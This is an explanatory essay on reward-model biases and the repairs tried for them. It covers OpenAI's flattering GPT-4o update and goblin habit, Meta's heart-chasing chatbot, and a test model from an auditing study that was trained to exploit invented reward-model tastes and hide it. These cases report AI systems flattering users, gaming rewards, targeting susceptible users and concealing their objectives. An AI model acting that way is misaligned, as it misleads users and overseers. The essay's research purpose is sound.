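Reward models usually score complete responses to ordinary requests rather than one-word answers. The best ones do well on the usual measure, which is how often they give the better response the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a demanding version of this test, built from new human-written prompts. Its 1,865 cases cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, precise instructions, staying on the subject, and ties. Each case outside the ties subset has one good response and three worse ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026).

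Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The highest score Fein and colleagues measured was 89.4%, from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that led the public leaderboard at the time. If errors were independent, a model would need to get each one-on-one comparison right about 96% of the time to reach that score. InstructGPT's reward model was right 72% of the time, but it was predicting choices on which people often disagreed.

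*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results in training. But Malik and colleagues report that scores on the new benchmark correlate strongly with later performance.

Reward models also seem to represent several aspects of a good answer separately. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) froze a range of reward models and trained simple classifiers on the list of numbers that each model feeds into its scoring layer. The classifiers predicted six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. With two categories per property, the best 8-billion-parameter model averaged 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline built from the same Llama model. With three categories, the figures were 67.0% and 62.0%. The gain was largest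 for harmlessness (90.9% against 80.4%) and only about three points for correctness.

The classifiers also distinguished wordy responses from brief ones 82% of the time. Their accuracy shows what information is available to the scoring layer, but not how much each property affects the score. Measuring that effect requires tests on edited texts.

### Five models and a controlled test

Fein and colleagues ran such tests on five reward models. Three came from Skywork's second series, one built on Llama 3.1 and two on Alibaba's Qwen3. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), was also built on Llama 3.1. The fifth, an older model from the OpenAssistant project, was built on DeBERTa, a much smaller language model.

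In most of the tests, the researchers used questions with known answers and changed one feature of each answer without changing whether it was correct. The table shows some of the results. Its figures are percentages, except in the hedging column, which shows how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost when the correct answer sounded unsure.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Prefers short correct answer to wrong one | Prefers long correct answer to wrong one | Loss from hedging | Sides with a mistaken user |
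|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 89.4 | 75.2 | 67.7 | 27.1 | 30.8 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 85.4 | 84.9 | 71.0 | 23.1 | 23.7 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 79.8 | 81.2 | 56.2 | 22.6 | 58.3 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 69.8 | 79.3 | 67.5 | 30.6 | 43.1 |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 26.4 | 49.5 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 63.3 |

### Length

For the length test, a language model attempted each of a set of grade-school math problems many times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. The same model then expanded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would rank the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often with the original and the expanded versions.

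The OpenAssistant model did no better than chance when the solutions were about equally long, but it preferred the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was long. The 84% alone could be mistaken for skill at mathematics. The four newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, penalized length enough to prefer wrong answers more often when the correct one was long. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 points, to little better than chance. Some of the penalty may be justified, since few people want 477 words on a grade-school problem and the rewriting could have introduced errors.

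The newer models still tended to score longer responses higher across the varied responses in RewardBench 2, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for OpenAssistant's model. A long response to an open question may contain more of what the user needs, while padding adds nothing to a finished calculation. A correlation between length and score is therefore poor evidence of bias unless the comparison holds quality fixed.

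### Hedging

To test confidence, Fein and colleagues worded each answer in two ways, one stating it flatly and the other opening with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a judge who knows the subject should rank a flat correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, then a flat wrong one.

The reward models departed from this order in two ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was the hedged one. When both answers were wrong, all five models generally scored the unhedged one higher. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, the leading Skywork model did so about 98% of the time. The only exception was the AllenAI model, which scored the hedged wording higher 63% of the time on one of the four question sets.

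InstructGPT's hedging, which OpenAI's instructions to contractors may have encouraged, suggests that reward models can also be biased against confident answers. The direction of the bias therefore probably comes from the choices in the training data, not from anything common to all reward models.

### Agreement with the user

For the sycophancy test, the researchers took questions whose answers a reward model had already ranked correctly and added a line in which the user suggested an answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored the user's answer between 24% and 63% of the time.

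Some of this may be reasonable, because a user's opinion is some evidence about the answer and should tip close calls. A model can rank the right answer first by only a tiny margin, and with four options, a model ranking at random would put it first a quarter of the time. That could explain much of the OpenAssistant model's 63%. This explanation is less convincing for the AllenAI model, which favored mistaken users' answers almost twice as often as the Skywork model built on the same version of Llama.

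Even when the user endorsed the right answer, the leading Skywork model failed to rank it first in about 11% of the cases where it had done so without a suggestion. Part of what looks like deference may therefore be sensitivity to changes in the prompt.

If people tended to choose responses that agreed with them, training would have raised the scores of such responses. A reward model could then favor siding with a mistaken user without a wish to be liked.

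### Answer order and familiar styles

All five models were also sensitive to the order of a question's answer options. OpenAssistant's model did better when the correct answer came last, and the other four did better when it came first. When the options appeared in a running sentence, moving the correct answer from first to last changed the leading Skywork model's accuracy by 24 points on math questions, but by less than 2 points on MMLU. Perhaps order matters most when the network can't work out the answer in a single pass, though Fein and colleagues didn't test this.

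The last test checked whether responses scored higher when they resembled a particular language model's writing. For 4,800 responses from 24 language models, the researchers measured how likely each response was under one particular model compared with nine others. A response that is unusually likely under Qwen, for example, reads like Qwen's own writing. The correlations with score averaged only about 0.1, ignoring sign, but all five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that resembled the output of Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

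The leading Skywork model favored text typical of Llama 3.1 and gave lower scores to text typical of the older Llama 2. This is weaker evidence of bias than the other tests provide, because the test did not control for answer quality. The model may have been responding to a familiar style, or to the better answers that newer models write.

### Subtracting a cue from the score

Fein and colleagues tried to remove these biases without retraining the reward models. Their method works on h, the list of numbers that the network feeds into its scoring layer. To remove the effect of hedging, for example, they proceed as follows:

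1. Run the reward model on several hundred answers, each in a hedged and a flat version, and record h every time.
2. Average h over the hedged versions and over the flat versions, and subtract one average from the other. The difference, rescaled to length 1, is a direction p that tracks hedging.
3. For each new response, measure how far h lies along p, and subtract that part.
4. Send what remains to the scoring layer, which computes a new score.

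In symbols, step 3 is:

h′ = h − α(p·h)p

Here p·h means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. The setting α controls how much to remove, and α = 1 removes everything along p. If the scoring layer is a weighted sum, r = w·h, the new score is:

r′ = r − α(p·h)(w·p)

The method therefore subtracts an amount that depends on how strongly the response shows the cue and how much weight the scoring layer gives the cue.

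Suppose h has only two numbers, one tracking correctness and the other tracking flat wording, and the scoring layer weights them by 2 and 3. A flat wrong answer with h = (0.2, 0.9) scores 3.1, higher than the 2.1 for a hedged correct answer with h = (0.9, 0.1). If p is (0, 1), the method deletes the second number, and the scores become 0.4 for the wrong answer and 1.8 for the correct one.

The actual results for hedging were close to this. The average loss of accuracy shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points, depending on the model. Before the repair, the leading Skywork model preferred the unhedged wording on MMLU about 99% of the time, whether or not it had ranked the question's answers correctly. Afterwards, it preferred the unhedged wording 65% of the time on questions it had ranked correctly and 34% of the time on those it had ranked incorrectly. So the network already had information about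 whether an answer was right, but the bonus for sounding sure had outweighed it.

The repair for length raised the AllenAI model's accuracy on long correct answers from 56% to 76% and barely changed its accuracy on short ones. It made no significant difference to the leading Skywork model. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell from 84% to 47%, because it had no other signal to use once length was removed. The repair for answer order helped some models and barely changed others.

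None of these repairs lowered the average RewardBench 2 score by more than a point, but they did little to improve the newer models in actual use. When each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to a math problem, removing the length cue raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the OpenAssistant model, and none of the others changed by more than 0.2 points.

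Removing a cue completely can also do harm. In another test, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and measured the correlation between the label a model preferred and whether the model had the answer right. Completely removing the cue raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in the leading Skywork model. The removal apparently erased something the Skywork model had learned about when confidence is justified.

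### Why agreement is harder to remove

The same method failed for sycophancy. On one set of reasoning questions, it reduced how often a wrong suggestion misled the 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model from 37% to 16%, but it also reduced how often a correct suggestion fixed the model's mistakes from 57% to 17%. On math questions, wrong suggestions misled the AllenAI model more often than before (89% of the time instead of 76%), and correct suggestions fixed its mistakes less often.

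This happens in the two-number example if p is (0.6, 0.8), because the cue's direction then overlaps with the direction for correctness. Removing the cue's direction also removes much of the information about which answer is correct. The wrong answer still scores higher, at 0.08 against −0.13 for the correct one.

Fein and colleagues checked this with linear classifiers trained on h. They measured success by the probability that a classifier ranks a random example from one group above a random example from the other, so 0.5 is chance. In the AllenAI model, a classifier separated long from short answers almost perfectly (0.996), and removing one direction lowered the score to 0.509. The classifiers were much worse at separating agreement with a mistaken user from agreement with a correct one, scoring between 0.49 and 0.77, with 0.61 for the leading Skywork model.

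The difference suggests that these biases enter the score in different ways. Hedging works much like a fixed penalty added to a judgment about the answer, so researchers can remove the penalty and keep the judgment. Agreement with the user seems to be part of the judgment itself. By the scoring layer, the network represents "the user believes this" and "this is right" in much the same way, and no adjustment to that layer can fully separate them. A better fix would probably require changing the earlier layers or the training data.

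The researchers also class sensitivity to style as a complex bias, but their evidence for this is less clear. Classifiers could detect it fairly well, and removing one direction lowered their scores to between 0.53 and 0.62, much as it did for length.

### When one repair feeds another bias

A correction to a reward model can work on test responses and still fail once a policy is trained on the corrected score. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with the leading Skywork model, subtracting 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. The responses became shorter but also more confident, and accuracy fell on open-ended trivia questions, though not on multiple-choice ones. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy did not change, so the penalty caused these effects. The penalty was heavy, since a gap of 8 points under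 the Bradley–Terry rule means near-certain preference, and a milder one might do less damage.

Removing one bias from a reward model can strengthen another. Suppose a reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of extra length and one point for each standard deviation of extra confidence. In the starting policy, longer answers tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. If both features follow bell curves and the KL penalty has strength β = 1, the optimal policy raises each feature by half a standard deviation, because each feature's own bonus raises it by one standard deviation and the other bonus lowers it by half. Without the length bonus, length falls half a standard deviation below its starting level. Confidence rises a full standard deviation above its starting level, twice the earlier increase, although its own bonus hasn't changed.

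A test on a fixed set of responses would miss this, because it would show only that length no longer raised the reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no measurement on a fixed set can distinguish a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere or lowers true quality. This holds even if the testers know the true quality of every response in the set, because the outcome depends on responses that the policy hasn't written yet.

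They recommend testing every repair on the output of at least two policies, after best-of-n selection or training, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy together. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed came with enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. The earlier best-of-64 test partly meets their recommendation because it examined the responses that a repaired reward model selected, but it used a single small policy and didn't track confidence or sycophancy.

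### Reweighting the choices

If the bias comes from the training data, developers can change the data. The developers of the newer Skywork models, for example, selected 26 million preference pairs from a pool of 40 million. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) kept a smaller Skywork dataset intact but changed how much each pair counts.

RM-Bench measures bias by presenting correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. In its Easy cases the correct response has the more elaborate style, in its Normal cases the styles match, and in its Hard cases the incorrect response is more elaborate. A reward model built on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters was right 87.6% of the time on Easy cases, 70.6% on Normal and 42.4% on Hard, where random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

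To find out which pairs were responsible, the researchers sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained network. If the versions that fitted a pair better also did better on Hard cases, that pair was worth more weight. They repeated this for every pair to estimate how each one affects performance on each group of cases. They then solved for weights that should make the model better on Hard cases and worse on Easy ones, and trained a new model with them.

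Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Hard cases and fell by 14.0 on Easy cases, which narrowed the gap between them from 45 points to 17. But accuracy on Normal cases, where style can't help or hurt, fell by 1.5 points, and overall accuracy hardly changed. The new model relied less on style but was no better at assessing content. A more detailed set of targets raised overall accuracy by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

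The weights seem to reflect properties of the data. Those computed for the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced bias in Gemma models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and to some extent in a Llama model. A side effect of reweighting was that the first reweighted model did badly on safety prompts that it should have answered. The researchers used the weights to trace most of this problem to a small group of training pairs.

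These methods work only if someone suspects a bias or a benchmark exposes it. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to propose which features had raised a response's score, without a list of suspected biases. They tested each proposal by adding the feature to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. For three reward models, at most 48% of the proposals passed both tests. Much of what affects a reward model's score is evidently still hard to describe.

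### Shortcuts inside the benchmark

RewardBench 2 also has surface cues. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose simple features of a text, such as its length or the number of items in a list, and tested whether they predicted which responses the benchmark marks as correct. Some did in five of the six subsets. In the subset on staying on topic, length and heavy formatting predicted the rejected responses. In mathematics, a teacherly opening predicted the correct response, and in the factual subset, headings were predictive. In the subset on precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate features was a significant predictor.

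The strongest cue was in the safety subset, where apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, meaning the odds of the associated label were 161 times as high with the phrase as without it. Refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, so this cue is partly legitimate. But a reward model could use it to score well without distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones that sound similar.

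Ravuru and Srivastava tested no reward models, so their results don't show how much of an 89% score comes from such cues. A crude preference for length isn't enough to produce that score, since the OpenAssistant model has one and scores close to chance. A penalty for length might help a little in the subset where rejected responses run long, and the newer models do penalize length in some settings. Researchers could measure the effect of these cues by training a simple classifier on them alone and checking its score. Until somebody does that, a high score is good evidence that a reward model can pick out the better response in these cases, but weaker evidence that it does so without relying on surface cues.

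### What a faithful predictor would do

A defender of reward models can object that most of these tests measure whether a model rewards correct answers, when it is meant to predict what people choose, and people are also swayed by length and confidence. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite earlier work in which people or other labelers chose the longer response in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. Longer answers often do contain more, and people who sound sure often do know more, so a predictor that ignored these signals would be less accurate.

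Some of the percentages also exaggerate the bias. Suppose 55 people in 100 prefer the flat wording of each answer. A perfect predictor would give the flat wording a lead of log(55/45), or 0.20. If researchers counted how often the flat wording scored higher, they would get 100%. The leading Skywork model's 98% on wrong answers is therefore compatible with a slight preference among people. Best-of-n selection also exaggerates a slight preference, even when the model predicts it accurately, because it keeps the flat version every time.

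This defense is weaker for the size of the effects. If people choose the longer response 56–63% of the time, a predictor given only which response is longer should score it 0.24 to 0.53 higher. According to work that Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite, reward models instead turned this mild imbalance into a strong correlation between length and score. The reward model in the early summarization experiments likewise favored long summaries more strongly than people did.

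Fein and colleagues made no such comparison for hedging and sycophancy, because they didn't ask people to judge the same answers. Readers who don't know a subject might well choose a confident wrong answer over a hedged correct one, and a reward model that did the same would predict their choice accurately. But these readers would be taking confidence as a sign of knowledge, and most would presumably change their minds if they learned the answer was wrong.

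Researchers could test this by showing the edited answers to two groups of people and telling only one group which answers are correct. If a reward model's scores matched the uninformed group's choices, it would be accurately predicting the preferences of people who can be fooled. If it penalized hedging more than either group did, the excess would be the model's own error.

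## Two reward signals at OpenAI that produced flattery and goblins

A biased scorer causes harm only when someone uses its scores. OpenAI has described two cases in which scores used in training helped give ChatGPT an unintended habit. It began flattering users in April 2025, and from November 2025 it mentioned goblins increasingly often. The scores seem to have been wrong in different ways, and only the goblin case suggests that the scorer misjudged the answers it scored.

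### An update that flattered its users

On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to release a new version of GPT-4o, one of the language models in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see there was a problem, and late that night staff changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation) to limit it. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

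OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included newer data and changes to how ChatGPT uses memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favors agreeable answers.

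A small change in the weights on the two signals can make training favor flattery. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total, the frank answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.62. At 40%, the frank answer scores 0.64 and the flattering one 0.66, so training pushes the policy toward flattery, although neither signal's scores have changed. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its weights.

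Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts. The small number of users who tried it in A/B tests also seemed to like it. But none of the evaluations used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

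Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. According to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found this version too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The version had won the A/B tests because users came back more often.

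The behavior was also broader than sycophancy as researchers often define it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the term for endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals it, and the tests of open reward models in the previous section likewise used questions with known answers. But encouraging someone to quit a job in a rage needn't involve a false belief, so a model could do well on those tests and still behave like the April update.

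### A fondness for creature metaphors

OpenAI took longer to notice the goblins. According to its *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Staff looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to check those words too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This didn't seem alarming at the time. Users reported phrases such as "because ovens are filthy little goblins", according to Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026).

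Goblin mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 and were especially common among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality whose system prompt instructed the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which made the mentions about 78 times as common per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

To find the cause, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. A reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words.

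The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure how much higher the scores were. But even a small bonus can produce a strong habit. Suppose 1 answer in 100 mentions a goblin before training, the bonus for mentioning one is 0.3, and the KL penalty has strength β = 0.1. If training reaches the optimum, the odds of a goblin rise about twentyfold (e³), and about 17 answers in 100 mention one.

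### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also multiplied without it. The company describes a feedback loop:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The policy uses that word more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of these answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.
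5. The model becomes still more likely to use the word.

Two findings support this account. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. Staff also found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

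Nerdy can account for a large share of the goblins even if mentions rose by the same proportion with and without its prompt. For example, if mentions rise from 1 in 100 responses to 10 in 100 with the prompt, and from 1 in 8,000 to 10 in 8,000 without it, both rates have risen tenfold, but goblins are still 80 times as common with the prompt.

Later experiments suggest which steps mattered most. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small open models to say "goblin" under one system prompt and tested them under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely, with goblin mentions only 10 to 17 percentage points less common under other prompts. When the training prompt was "Playful Mentor", the gap was 62 points. If ChatGPT resembles these models, training under the Nerdy prompt alone would have left the habit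 fairly contained, and reusing the answers as general training data could have caused much of the spread. But Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by imitation, not reward, so their results don't establish what happened at OpenAI.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex not to mention goblins, pigeons or various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* also reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn out of text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

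### What OpenAI hasn't disclosed

OpenAI calls both sources of scores "reward signals" and doesn't explain how it built them. The Nerdy scores might have come from a learned reward model, from a language model that graded answers against a description of the personality, or from something else. Mother Jones attributes the high scores for playful answers to human evaluators, but OpenAI doesn't mention any in its account.

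Reinforcement learning scores new answers that no user has seen, so OpenAI needed a way to turn past thumbs ratings into scores for new text. A network trained to predict a thumbs-up would be an obvious choice, but OpenAI doesn't say that it used one. Without more evidence, neither incident counts as a failure of a learned reward model. Both show what can happen when a company trains a policy on a score that differs from what it wants.

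*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) documents a similar system at Meta in much more detail, and that system did use a learned reward model. Meta's engineers trained the model to predict whether a user of the company's chatbot would respond to a message with a heart, which only about 0.1% of messages receive. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which real users gave hearts.

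The team then trained policies on these scores along with separate scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the policy with the most weight on hearts received 28% more hearts than the baseline, or about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Its tone became bubblier, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received a heart, because people often leave one at the end of a conversation. The share of the policy's responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in one conversation it kept saying goodbye in response to repeated gibberish.

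### A wrong target or a wrong prediction

A scorer has a wrong target if it accurately predicts people's recorded reactions but those reactions are a poor guide to what people want. It makes a wrong prediction if it misjudges the reactions or any other quality it is meant to measure. More data of the same kind can correct a wrong prediction, but it makes a scorer with a wrong target better at predicting the wrong thing. A wrong target therefore differs from the overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where more data and larger reward models helped.

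The flattery seems to have come mainly from a wrong target. People who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it, as expected if training had successfully optimized for approval. Meta's case is clearer, because hearts became more common while helpfulness fell. Its 0.95 correlation is for averages over whole chatbots, so it doesn't show how well the network judged individual messages. The network probably overestimated how many people would give a heart to the farewells to gibberish, so one reward model can have both a wrong target and wrong predictions.

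A thumbs-up records a reaction to a single answer, and people may enjoy a compliment the first time but find it cloying by the tenth. OpenAI said that it hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A reward signal could predict every first reaction correctly and still favor an update that drew a backlash once everyone had it. We don't know whether OpenAI's signal was that accurate.

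The goblin case looks more like a wrong prediction. OpenAI wanted a playful style, but the scorer also rewarded mentions of goblins, which were a by-product of that style. The word "goblin" was a spurious cue, much like length in a summary. However, OpenAI's audit compared whole answers, and those with goblins may have been more playful in other ways too. Staff could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and rescoring the otherwise unchanged answer.

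A more charitable reading is that each answer deserved its high score and the only problem was that the same joke kept turning up. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. A scorer that rates one answer at a time cannot detect repetition across answers. The story-writing policy that began 94% of its stories with the same line earned high scores despite a similar fault. If the word itself earned the bonus, the scorer measured playfulness poorly. But it may have scored single answers well if the problem was repetition, in which case the fault lies in a training setup that never measured variety.

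### When feedback records means as ends

Approval can be the wrong target even by the user's own standards, because people often choose things for their expected effects. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. If she eats them for her health, a helpful assistant should look for healthier ice cream, but an assistant that assumes she likes vegetables will serve her more of them.

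Standard reward learning makes the same mistake by assuming that people judge only what they are shown. Marklund and colleagues study the case where people also consider where each option leads. They prove that, if people compare single steps and data is unlimited, the learned reward measures how promising a situation's future is rather than how good the situation is in itself.

Even a slight confusion of this kind can be disastrous. In their main example, with illustrative numbers, an agent does a chore that costs 1 point and then collects a prize worth 20. After collecting the prize, it has to wait an average of 100 steps before it can do the chore again. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 19 points, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward for the chore is +1 instead of −1, because people know that the chore leads to the prize. Under the learned reward, the agent earns 1 point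 per step by repeating the chore without collecting the prize, but only 0.21 per step from full rounds. It therefore never collects the prize, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent trained on a learned reward stayed at the top of a ladder and never finished the level. The proof covers only the simple example and doesn't apply directly to a chatbot whose training scores each response separately, since the policy can't earn more reward by staying in one place. But a thumbs-up is ambiguous in the same way as the choice of vegetables, because a user may enjoy praise for its own sake or value it as a sign that her plan will work.

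A user can also misjudge the answer she is rating. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot about her plan to open a café. One answer praises the plan warmly, and the other warns drily that the rent would swallow most of her income. She values accuracy at 3 points and warmth at 1. She believes both answers are accurate, so she gives the praise 4 points and the warning 3. In fact the praise is inaccurate, so by her own values it is worth only 1 point. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a reward model that had learned her ratings would predict a 73% chance that she chooses the praise. It would predict her choice correctly while giving the higher score to the answer that serves her worse.

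*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback based on what the evaluator believed she saw. The woman's choice would then count in favor of answers that are both warm and accurate, rather than warm answers regardless of accuracy. It is difficult to know what she believed, and even with that knowledge, her choices may not be enough to infer everything she values. If every answer she compares seems accurate to her, for example, we can't infer from her choices how much she values accuracy.

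Lang and Forré give the example of someone who rates computer code and misses a security flaw. If he never notices such a flaw, his ratings can't show whether he likes or hates them. Adding code with a flaw he does notice would show which, even if he still misses the other one. Lang and Forré suggest using large pretrained models to estimate what evaluators believe, but their work is theoretical and they leave experiments to future research.

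OpenAI planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This could help with the café, because a year later the woman would know more about how good the advice was. But Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to predict. Coming back is also an imperfect sign of benefit, since the flattering version of ChatGPT won on that measure, according to the New York Times.

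### The habit belonged to the policy

In both incidents, the scorer only rated text that the policy had written. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes a similar division in sycophancy, where the policy amplifies a bias toward agreement that the reward model learned from its data. In the goblin incident, the policy developed a habit of mentioning goblins and carried it into conversations where nobody had asked for a nerdy mentor.

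Removing a faulty scorer may therefore not be enough, since the habit can survive in the policy's parameters and in text that later models learn from. Developers can also limit the habit's spread to other prompts without changing any scorer. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for changing how a model behaves when it has no special system prompt. In one model, this cut goblin mentions under unfamiliar prompts from 39% to about 5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose from 56% to 61%.

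A policy can also learn distinctions that its scorer never had to make. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which policies trained on user feedback learned to target susceptible users when those users' traits were visible. For the policies to learn this, the feedback only had to be more favorable when the targeting worked.

A reward model that pursues nothing can still do harm, because the harm depends on how people and programs use its scores. Similarly, a thermometer that reads two degrees low will make an incubator too hot. With ChatGPT, the harm could go beyond an irritating tone. *Position* (2026) describes reports of people losing touch with reality while a chatbot kept affirming their interpretation of events. The April update can't explain all such cases. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost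 touch with reality* (2025), a syndicated New York Times article, OpenAI's leaders were already receiving puzzling emails in March from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

A scorer that has no goals is safer in one respect, because it won't try to steer events toward the answers it scores highly. But it also has no reason to object when training goes wrong. A person grading ChatGPT's answers might have complained after seeing goblins in so many of them, while a scorer that reads each answer separately would keep giving the same bonus.

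## A language model trained to pursue what reward models favour

Training gave ChatGPT a goblin habit that earned high scores, but a policy can pick up such a habit without any information about the scorer. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a version of Claude Haiku that researchers at Anthropic trained first on documents about what reward models supposedly score highly, and then to act on that information. They built it as a test for auditors, who had to work out what was wrong with it. It contrasts well with a reward model because it combines knowledge of what a scorer rewards with a tendency to produce it.

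The 52 tastes described in the documents are fictional. They include a liking for chocolate in recipes, numbers written with a decimal place, and any country's population quoted in parentheses. The documents credit the discovery to a nonexistent University of Oxford study, supposedly published in *Nature*. Later papers reprint some of this training text, and the model has cited the study in its answers, so a reader who sees a passage out of context could mistake it for research. The biases toward confidence and agreement that Fein and colleagues measured are real and unrelated to this list.

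Most later work uses a public copy of the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. (A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it, as biologists study mice bred to have a disease.)

### From invented facts to a goal

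In the first of three training stages, Llama learned to predict the text of the documents, which taught it the 52 claims much as pretraining teaches a model facts about geography.

The second stage trained the model to act on the claims. For each of many ordinary prompts, Sheshadri and colleagues generated six answers, four of them under an instruction to get the highest possible reward-model score. A language model then gave each answer one point for every invented bias it exploited. A recipe for onion soup that included chocolate and called for "2.0 onions" would get 2 points. The researchers paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring ones and used DPO to make the model favor the high scorers. Anthropic trained the original version by imitation of examples followed by reinforcement learning. The copy was trained without a reward model that had these biases, since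 the points came from the language model's count.

The last stage trained the model not to admit what it was doing. This fits the rest of its training, because one of the invented biases is that reward models give very low scores to answers that admit flaws caused by RLHF.

### Five biases left out of the training

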